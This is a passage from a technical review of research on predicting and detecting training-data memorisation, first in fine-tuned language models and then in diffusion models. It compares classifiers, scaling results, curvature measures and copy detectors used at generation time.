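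Borkar and colleagues don't specify whether the new rate covers the remaining 900,000 sequences or the original million, which affects how to interpret the fall. If it covers only the remaining 900,000, the rate may have fallen just because the deleted sequences can't count as memorised, whatever the new model does. The random control doesn't rule out this explanation, because deleting sequences at random removes memorised and ordinary ones in the same proportion and so leaves the rate unchanged.

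For OpenWebMath, FineWeb and PG-19, the absence of the deleted sequences would by itself account for essentially the whole fall. WildChat's rate fell by about half a point more than expected, but deleting random conversations also lowered it by a third of a point, perhaps because this removed some of the copies.

The Stack's rate is harder to explain, because it stayed three times as high as the estimate. The new model may have memorised code that the first one hadn't, as in the privacy onion effect. If the rate covers the original million, the model may also have completed some deleted code from near-copies. The estimate could also be wrong. The precision and recall on the new sample imply that 2.0% of its code counted as memorised, not 3.72%, so the two experiments probably used different samples or counting rules. An estimate based on the number of memorised sequences the classifier found,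 instead of its recall, comes to 2.2%, close to the measured rate.

On either estimate, the absence of the deleted sequences is enough to explain most of the fall. The experiment is good evidence that the classifier finds sequences worth deleting, but weak evidence that deleting them protects the remaining sequences.

In the distillation study, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues deleted the 706 examples that their student model had memorised and trained it again. The new student memorised only four examples, none of which the first had memorised. Deleting memorised examples therefore led to little memorisation of others in this case, although the researchers already knew which examples the model had memorised and did not have to predict them.

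### Four routes to memorisation

Not every memorised sequence is easy to learn. Borkar and colleagues divided memorised sequences into four groups by how the base model responds to them. Sequences with a low start have an average loss below 0.1 per token, which corresponds to a typical token probability above 90%. The base model can already nearly reproduce many of these. For each of the other sequences, the researchers compared the one-step loss drop with that of sequences whose starting loss was within about 10% of its own. They called the drop fast if it was in the top quarter, slow if in the bottom quarter, and moderate otherwise. The table gives each group's share for Pythia-1.4B.

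| Dataset | Low start | Fast drop | Moderate drop | Slow drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Stack | 18% | 44% | 29% | 9% |
| OpenWebMath | 20% | 61% | 16% | 3% |
| FineWeb | 23% | 39% | 31% | 7% |
| PG-19 | 14% | 56% | 25% | 5% |
| Enron | 16% | 57% | 23% | 4% |
| WildChat | 6% | 28% | 45% | 21% |

If memorisation were unrelated to learning speed, we would expect about a quarter of the memorised sequences without a low starting loss to be learned fast, half at a moderate speed and a quarter slowly. WildChat comes close to this split. Its memorised conversations are hardly easier to learn than others with the same starting loss, which helps explain why the classifier does worst on WildChat.

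The examples that Borkar and colleagues print are mostly boilerplate. The FineWeb examples include cookie notices, a research firm's disclaimer and part of the US Declaration of Independence. The PG-19 examples include the copyright warning that Project Gutenberg puts at the start of its ebooks, and several OpenWebMath examples come from an advertisement for an exam-practice timer.

Borkar and colleagues investigated what makes a sequence easy to learn by counting how often eight-token runs from its ending occurred in the Pile, Pythia's pretraining dataset. For code, the median count was 97,500 for low-start sequences, 637 for fast ones, 223 for moderate ones and 114 for slow ones. The order was the same on every dataset except PG-19, where the last three groups were nearly equal.

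Whether the model then memorised a sequence word for word depended more on the rest of the fine-tuning data. Borkar and colleagues compared each memorised sequence with unmemorised ones from the same group that had a similar starting loss and loss drop. In OpenWebMath's fast group, the median number of matching eight-token runs elsewhere in the fine-tuning data was 4,700 for memorised sequences and 35 for unmemorised ones. In WildChat's moderate group, the figures were 5,100 and 105. Enron was an exception for Pythia, probably because so many emails share headers and disclaimers, but the memorised emails did have more overlap when it was counted in 32-token runs.

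None of the six features measures this repetition directly. An obvious improvement would be to add a count of overlapping runs, which doesn't require a model. This idea has some support. In experiments with email addresses, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues found that overlap was the best predictor of which addresses a model would start to reveal later in training.

### Using the classifier on other data and models

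A classifier trained on one dataset usually worked on the others. For Pythia-1.4B, the AUC on a new dataset was between 0.907 and 0.998, except on WildChat, where it was between 0.765 and 0.849. Moving to another model family lowered the average AUC only from 0.964 to 0.924.

Different model families don't necessarily memorise the same text. The relationship the classifier has learned between the features and memorisation carries over to a new base model, but the features have to be measured again on that model. In the distillation study, Pythia, OLMo-2 and Qwen-3 models fine-tuned on the same web pages had no memorised examples in common. Largely the same texts were compressible for all three families, but the examples that one family had memorised had high perplexity for the others. Different tokenisers may be part of the reason, since they also put the 50-token boundaries in different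 places.

Models in the same family memorise many of the same sequences. Qwen-2.5 14B memorised between 93% and 95% of the sequences that Qwen-2.5 0.5B memorised. A classifier trained on the small model's results predicted the large model's memorisation with an AUC of 0.965 on FineWeb, 0.909 on The Stack and 0.734 on WildChat. On The Stack, it did as well as a classifier trained on the 14B model's own results.

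The classifier therefore avoids much of the difficulty that Biderman and colleagues had when they forecast memorisation from smaller Pythia models. The 0.5B model memorised only about a quarter of the sequences that the 14B model memorises from The Stack, but the classifier can also flag sequences that the small model never memorised.

### Larger models memorise more

Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned five sizes of Qwen-2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on three of the datasets. The share of sequences that the models memorised grew roughly as a power of the parameter count $N$.

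| Dataset | Growth | 95% interval for the exponent | Effect of ten times the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Stack | $N^{0.43}$ | 0.15 to 0.72 | 2.7 times as many memorised |
| WildChat | $N^{0.39}$ | 0.15 to 0.63 | 2.5 times as many |
| FineWeb | $N^{0.83}$ | 0.74 to 0.92 | 6.8 times as many |

With only five sizes, the first two exponents are uncertain, and extending any of the three to much larger models would be risky.

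As memorisation becomes more common, precision rises and recall falls. On The Stack, precision at 1% was 53% for the smallest model and 71% for the largest, while recall fell from 29.5% to 8.8%. Recall again fell mostly because the list is limited to 1% of sequences. The 14B model memorised about 8% of the code, so even a perfect list could contain only an eighth of what the model memorised. But the ranking also got worse, with the AUC falling from 0.969 to 0.909.

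### The cost of a forecast

Slack and Al Moubayed can warn of memorisation only after a full pass of fine-tuning. This can be late, because they found that much of the memorisation happens before the model reaches its best perplexity on new text. Dentan and colleagues pause training after 0.2 to 0.4 of a pass and then run the model once over every example. Together, these two steps take about as much compute as two-thirds of a fine-tuning pass.

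Forecasting before training doesn't necessarily save computation. The one-step loss drop requires a gradient and a second loss calculation for every sequence, which takes about as much computation as a pass of fine-tuning. Across their whole study, Borkar and colleagues spent about 1,100 GPU hours on features and 370 on fine-tuning and testing for memorisation. A company planning a single pass could probably use less computation by fine-tuning a trial model, testing every sequence and discarding the model. Ranking by perplexity avoids most of this computation because it needs only one loss calculation per sequence.

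### What the labels record

Dentan and colleagues' results look less impressive at first. Their best AUC for the language model Gemma 7B on exam questions was 0.776. With their recommended settings, the method caught 65.8% of memorised examples on average and raised false alarms on 23.3% of the others. If 2.8% of examples are memorised, as in one of their experiments, only about one in thirteen flagged examples would actually be memorised.

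But they were predicting whether an attack could tell that an example had been in the training data. The attack used 100 additional models, each trained on a different random subset. In their tests, this measure of memorisation had a rank correlation of 0.75 to 0.88 with counterfactual memorisation.

Dentan and colleagues look for examples that the partly trained model fits badly, while Borkar and colleagues find that memorised sequences are usually the ones a model fits most easily. Both can be right, because counterfactual memorisation and extraction are different measures. A hard example leaves more room for counterfactual memorisation, since models do badly on it when it is left out of training. Extraction requires only that the model completes the text, and a model needs less training to complete easy text.

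Borkar and colleagues label sequences by whether they can be extracted, not by their counterfactual influence. They exclude text that the base model could already complete, so the extraction can be attributed to the fine-tuning run as a whole, but they don't test whether it depends on any particular sequence in the run. In the fine-tuning experiments in *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), models could complete a planted secret code without any detectable memorisation when the surrounding text already gave the code away. In the six datasets, repetition is the more likely reason for completion and memorisation to diverge. Project Gutenberg's copyright warning in PG-19 is much like the legal notice that appears in a thousand documents.

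## Which images a diffusion model memorises first

Borkar and colleagues could test every fine-tuning sequence by prompting the model with the sequence's first 50 tokens. An image has no opening tokens to prompt with, so researchers usually find memorised images by generating many samples and comparing them with the training set.

### Near-copies and duplicates in Stable Diffusion

The best-known search is by Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*. They measured the distance between two pictures $a$ and $b$ as

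$$\ell_2(a, b) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (a_i - b_i)^2},$$

where $d$ is the number of pixel values, each between 0 and 1. A prompt with the name Ann Graham Lotz reproduced a Wikipedia portrait at a distance of 0.031. A recognisable picture of Barack Obama did not count as a copy, because every training image was more than 0.3 away from it.

Stable Diffusion was trained on 160 million images, too many to test individually. Nasr and colleagues expected that duplicated images were far more likely to be memorised, so they took the 350,000 most duplicated images and generated 500 pictures from each one's caption, 175 million in total. Different starting noise normally produces different pictures, so they flagged a caption if at least ten of its 500 pictures were nearly identical. They compared pictures tile by tile because plain grey backgrounds had made unrelated pictures look similar.

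According to *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026), the search found 94 training images within a distance of 0.15, or 109 when people judged the copies by eye. The count of 94 is about one in 3,700 of the images tested, even though the search tested only the most likely candidates. Nasr and colleagues recovered 1,280 of the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10 from small models trained on different subsets of it.

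The Stable Diffusion search covered only duplicated images, so it can't show how much duplication matters. Ma, Li and colleagues (2024) ran a controlled test in *An Inversion-based Measure of Memorization for Diffusion Models*. They trained models on two collections of faces, with a tenth of the pictures in each repeated, and counted how many training images reappeared among 10,000 outputs.

| Times repeated | Images reproduced, 250 of 2,500 faces repeated | Images reproduced, 600 of 6,000 faces repeated |
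|---|---|---|
| Not repeated | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 65 | 2 |
| 10 | 237 | 186 |
| 15 | 245 | 323 |
| 20 | 231 | 375 |

Duplication increases copying, but a model can also copy images that appear only once in its training data. When Ma and colleagues trained a model on only the 250 faces, with no duplicates, it reproduced none of them after the standard number of passes through the data and 181 after four times as many.

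### Strings with known probabilities

Some images may be easier to memorise than others even if each occurs only once in the training data. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models memorise rare or common examples first. Nobody knows the true probability of a photograph, so the study began with strings of symbols generated by known rules.

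For example, suppose a small grammar turns a starting symbol into "df" 60% of the time, "dd" 30% of the time and "fd" 10% of the time. Each "d" then becomes "hh", "gi" or "hg" with equal probability, and each "f" becomes "ig", "ii" or "gh", also with equal probability. The string "hhig" can only come from "df", so its probability is 0.6 × 1/3 × 1/3, or 0.067. The string "ighh" comes from "fd" and has a probability of 0.011. Their log-likelihoods are −2.7 and −4.5, so "ighh" is rarer, although both strings contain the same pairs of letters.

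The grammar in the experiment had four levels, six symbols per level and four rules for each symbol. It could produce 6.4 billion different strings of 16 symbols. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues made some rules more common than others at one level and kept all rules equally likely at the other levels. They trained diffusion models on 20,000 distinct strings and generated 100,000 strings from each model at regular checkpoints. A training string's time to memorisation was the first checkpoint at which it appeared in these outputs.

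The models first learned to generate valid new strings and only later began to copy training strings. On average, they reproduced more probable training strings earlier than less probable ones, and the time to memorisation varied almost linearly with log-likelihood. Duplication can't explain the difference, since no string occurred twice.

A common string is also more likely to be generated by chance, but the effect is too small to matter in the main experiment, where the unequal rules were at the second level. A model that followed the rules perfectly would generate even the most common string in fewer than one in 4,000 batches of 100,000 strings.

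### Memorising parts before wholes

Common strings probably have an advantage because their parts occur in many other training strings. To measure copying of parts, Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues looked at half-strings of eight symbols. Some generated halves will match training data by chance, so they calculated

$$\lambda = \frac{P_{\text{observed}} - P_{\text{fair}}}{1 - P_{\text{fair}}}.$$

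$P_{\text{observed}}$ is the share of generated halves that occur in the training set, and $P_{\text{fair}}$ is the share expected if the model picks evenly from all valid halves. If these are 44% and 30%, $\lambda$ is 0.2, as if the model copied a fifth of the halves from the training set and picked the rest evenly.

This measure rose before the models copied any whole strings, so a search for complete copies would miss the start of memorisation. It rose fastest for the most common rules. In this early stage, the models also generated common parts too often, which the researchers call "slop", and rare parts too rarely.

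When the unequal rules were at the top level, which determines the overall type of string, the models reproduced rare and common strings at about the same time. They also took longer to memorise the whole training set when it contained more rare material, especially if the variety was at higher levels.

### Common faces first

Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues then trained a model on 10,000 photographs of celebrities. They estimated how common each face was from 38 labelled attributes, such as baldness or lipstick, allowing for attributes that tend to occur together. They counted an output as a copy if its distance from the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance from the second nearest. On average, the model copied faces with common combinations of attributes earlier than faces with rarer ones.

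The definition of a copy probably makes this result less likely, because a common face is more likely to have a close lookalike in the training set, and an output then has to be very close to the face to count as a copy. On the other hand, the attributes leave out much of what makes a photograph unusual, such as its background. The published results are also averages over groups of similar rarity, so they don't show how well rarity would rank individual images.

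Training was much longer than usual, with up to 125,000 passes over the faces. The order in which images are memorised may be different in a commercial model trained with only a few passes over its data.

### Common images and high self-influence

The long-tail account and the high-scoring outliers in van den Burg and Williams' experiments suggest that models memorise rare examples most. Both findings can be true, because self-influence doesn't measure how soon a model generates an example.

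The bell curve fitted to 0, 1, 2, 3 and 14 often generates values near 3 and almost never generates values near 14, but the self-influence of 14 is a hundred times that of 3. This shows that the two rankings can differ. It doesn't explain why a neural network copies common images first, because the bell curve can't copy individual points.

Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues didn't remove any of the strings and retrain their models. A model that has memorised common halves might assemble a training string from halves it saw in other strings. Removing the string would then have little effect, as with the passages that language models completed even after every exact copy was removed from the training data. If the model can't assemble the string this way, even a very common string could have high self-influence.

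### Loss curvature and leaving images out

An early warning needs a measurement for each image. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* proposes the curvature of the denoising loss with respect to the picture:

$$\text{Curv}(x) = \lVert \nabla_x^2 L(x, \theta) \rVert_F^2.$$

Curvature here measures how sharply the loss bends as an image's pixels change. It is the sum of the squares of all the second derivatives of the loss with respect to those pixels, averaged over training runs. The curvature in an influence function instead concerns changes to the model's parameters.

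The main theorem limits how much leaving out an image can change the loss on it. If $d$ is the distance to the nearest other training image, the limit has the form

$$|\text{change in loss}| \le C + \gamma d + \tfrac{3}{2}\kappa d^2 + \tfrac{2}{3}\rho d^3.$$

Here $\kappa$ is the size of the curvature at the missing image, $\gamma$ is the slope of the loss at its neighbour, and $\rho$ limits how fast the curvature can change. $C$ is the difference between the full model's loss on the image and the retrained model's loss on the neighbour. (The published version uses the squared curvature for $\kappa$, which can make the limit too low when the curvature is small. The argument works with the unsquared size.)

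A low limit would guarantee that an image has little self-influence, but an image with a high limit may also have little. In the bell curve, the curvature is 1 at every point, so it can't distinguish 14 from 3. The distance to the nearest neighbour can, because it is 11 units for 14 and one unit for 3. Calculating $\kappa$ exactly also requires retraining the model without the image, which a quick signal is supposed to avoid.

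The researchers tested the theorem on models trained on 128 and 1,024 ImageNet pictures. They removed the ten most memorised pictures together, retrained the models, and compared the curvature at these pictures with the difference in loss between the full and retrained models. The two measures roughly followed each other through most of training, but late in training the curvature rose while the loss difference kept growing.

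This is weak support for a ranking. The researchers chose the ten pictures after the model had memorised them and removed no weakly memorised pictures for comparison. Two quantities can also change together during training without ranking the pictures in the same order. In a separate test on faces, the curvature of an individual image did not predict how often the model copied it. Copied images did have higher curvature than uncopied ones when copying began, but a difference measured at that point does not show that curvature can predict copying in advance.

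Average curvature is more useful as a warning about the whole model. In a model trained on 128 faces, the averages for training images and new images separated at about the point where copying accelerated. The researchers suggest stopping training when the relative gap between these averages becomes large. On ImageNet, however, the gap peaked only after memorisation was already high, so stopping at the peak would be too late.

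### How long copying took to begin

The same ImageNet experiments show how strongly copying depends on training set size. Each training step used 128 images, so we can convert steps into passes over the data.

| Training images | Step at which lasting copying began | Approximate passes by then | Highest reported share of copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 99.8% |
| 256 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 95.5% |
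| 512 | 7,000 | 1,750 | 85.0% |
| 1,024 | 20,000 | 2,500 | 19.9% |
| 2,048 | 100,000 | 6,250 | 0.57% |

With 4,096 images, the model produced three isolated copies among 10,000 outputs at one checkpoint but no lasting memorisation. These experiments therefore concern small datasets whose images are repeated thousands of times, and a signal that works here may not work on a large collection where most images appear only a few times.

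### Measuring how much starting noise leads to an image

Ma and colleagues developed a different measure for trained models. They look for a distribution of starting noise from which the model always regenerates a chosen image, and keep that distribution as close as possible to ordinary noise. If ordinary noise works, the model generates the image all the time, but if only very unusual noise works, the image will rarely appear.

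The distribution has a mean $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for each noise value, and the score is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \left(\mu_i^2 + \sigma_i^2 - \log \sigma_i^2 - 1\right).$$

Lower scores mean stronger memorisation. A noise value that can follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 adds nothing to the score, while one limited to a standard deviation of 0.1 adds 1.81.

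To test the measure, Ma and colleagues generated a million images with a CIFAR-10 model and found near-copies of 99 training images. They compared those 99 with 1,000 other training images.

| Measure | AUC | Copied images found at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the estimated noise | 0.981 | 41.4% |
| Loss on the estimated image | 0.180 | 0% |
| Leave-one-out change in likelihood | 0.418 | 0% |
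| Starting-noise measure | 0.997 | 89.9% |

Both losses are computed from the same network errors, weighted differently across noise levels, but most copied images rank near the top by one loss and near the bottom by the other. Ma and colleagues conclude that losses aren't comparable between images. A loss low enough for the model to reproduce one image may be too high for another, and the model could even reproduce some images outside its training set at a higher loss than some images inside it.

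The poor leave-one-out result is weaker evidence against the measure than it looks. Ma and colleagues divided the data into ten parts only once, so they had just one model trained without each image, and the scores may have been noisy. CIFAR-10 also contains many near-duplicates, which would lower the leave-one-out scores of any copied images among them, so the scores measured something different from the test.

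The starting-noise measure relies on an automatic test for a successful copy, which often failed on the small CIFAR-10 pictures, so Ma and colleagues reviewed the errors by hand and corrected the scores. This makes the comparison with the noise loss less reliable.

The measure also did poorly at ranking faces with the same number of copies in the training set. In the model that reproduced 181 of its 250 training faces, the published overlap implies that 131 of those 181 were among the 181 faces with the lowest scores, which is the number expected by chance. With three times the standard training, 120 faces reappeared, and 59 of them were among the 120 with the lowest scores, compared with 58 expected by chance. A sample of 10,000 outputs gives only a rough list of memorised faces, but these results provide no evidence that the scores can rank them.

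### Detecting copies during generation

A developer needs to rank the training images by memorisation risk to delete the risky ones, but can check each picture as the model generates it if the goal is only to keep copies from reaching users.

*Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Jing, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a detector that checks all 18 denoising steps. At each step, it measures either how strongly the network's output responds to its input or how unevenly its internal channels are active. A small network turns the measurements so far into a score, and the detector raises an alarm if the score crosses a threshold.

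Repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm. With a 5% false-alarm rate at each step, 18 independent checks would flag about 60% of ordinary pictures. To limit false alarms over the whole generation, Jing and colleagues recorded the highest score from each of 383 ordinary generations and set the threshold so that about 5% of these scores exceeded it.

The detector detected 99.8% of copies with the first measurement and 99.6% with the second, with false-alarm rates of 4.4% and 5.0%. It typically flagged images before the halfway point. Noise strength starts at 80 and falls to 5.3 by the eighth step. At the decision, it averaged 5.4 for the first measurement and 7.7 for the second.

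However, the detector was tested on unusually clear cases. The CIFAR-10 model had trained on 100 images repeated 50 times each. Jing and colleagues counted outputs as copies if their similarity to a training image was above 0.9 and as ordinary if it was below 0.5. They excluded the 17,015 of 25,000 outputs that fell in between, so the detector's performance on those is unknown.

Its usefulness also depends on how common copies are. If a large model produces one near-copy per million pictures, a 5% false-alarm rate means about 50,000 false alarms for each copy. That would be far too many for people to review, but regenerating every flagged picture would add only about 5% to the number of generations.

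### A spectral signature of memorised outputs

In *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories*, Jaziri, Mundt and colleagues (2026) studied how the network's output responds to small changes in the noisy picture. At intermediate noise levels, one direction of change came to dominate the response, especially in generations that ended as copies. The response then spread across many directions again. After that, disturbing the picture changed the final result much less if the model was heading towards a memorised image.

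Their detector measures the later spread once, after the picture is finished. It adds a small fixed disturbance and estimates

$$\frac{(\operatorname{tr} J)^2}{\lVert J \rVert_F^2},$$

where $J$ contains the derivatives of the network's output with respect to the picture. For four independent directions with equal responses, the value is 4. If the responses are 3, 1, 0 and 0, it is 1.6. Close to an isolated memorised image, the network should respond equally in every direction, because any departure from the image looks like noise to remove.

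Jaziri and colleagues tested this detector on a model trained on 4,096 celebrity faces. On 1,000 new outputs, its AUC was 0.956. At the chosen threshold, it identified 89.8% of copies and wrongly flagged 11.4% of other pictures. For a related type of generator called rectified flow, the AUC was 0.870 and the detector identified only 40.3% of copies. Each check took less than a tenth of a second.

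Reversing the part of each denoising update that lies along the dominant direction reduced the share of memorised outputs late in training from 51.6% to 7.6%. This is good evidence that the direction matters for copying during generation, but it doesn't identify which training images are responsible.

### Testing an early ranking by removal

One could rank training images by how often a detector flags outputs as copies of them, but only after the model had started copying. This would also rank the images by resemblance, which does not reliably indicate influence.

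A direct test would be to score every training image before the model starts producing copies, then finish training and record which images it reproduces. Researchers would then retrain the model without the high-scoring images and, separately, without low-scoring images that have the same number of near-duplicates. Repeating this with several seeds would show whether removing a high-scoring image stops the model from generating it, and whether other images are memorised instead.

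None of these studies does all of this. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues could calculate their measure of rarity before training, but they didn't test it by removing images. In the curvature experiment, images were removed, but they were chosen after memorisation had occurred. The starting-noise measure and the detectors need a model that already generates copies.

Dai and Gifford's leave-one-out experiments on digits show that the test would be feasible on a small dataset. A similar experiment with saved early checkpoints could compare rarity, loss and curvature on the same images, but attribution decay would make it harder to repeat on a large training set.
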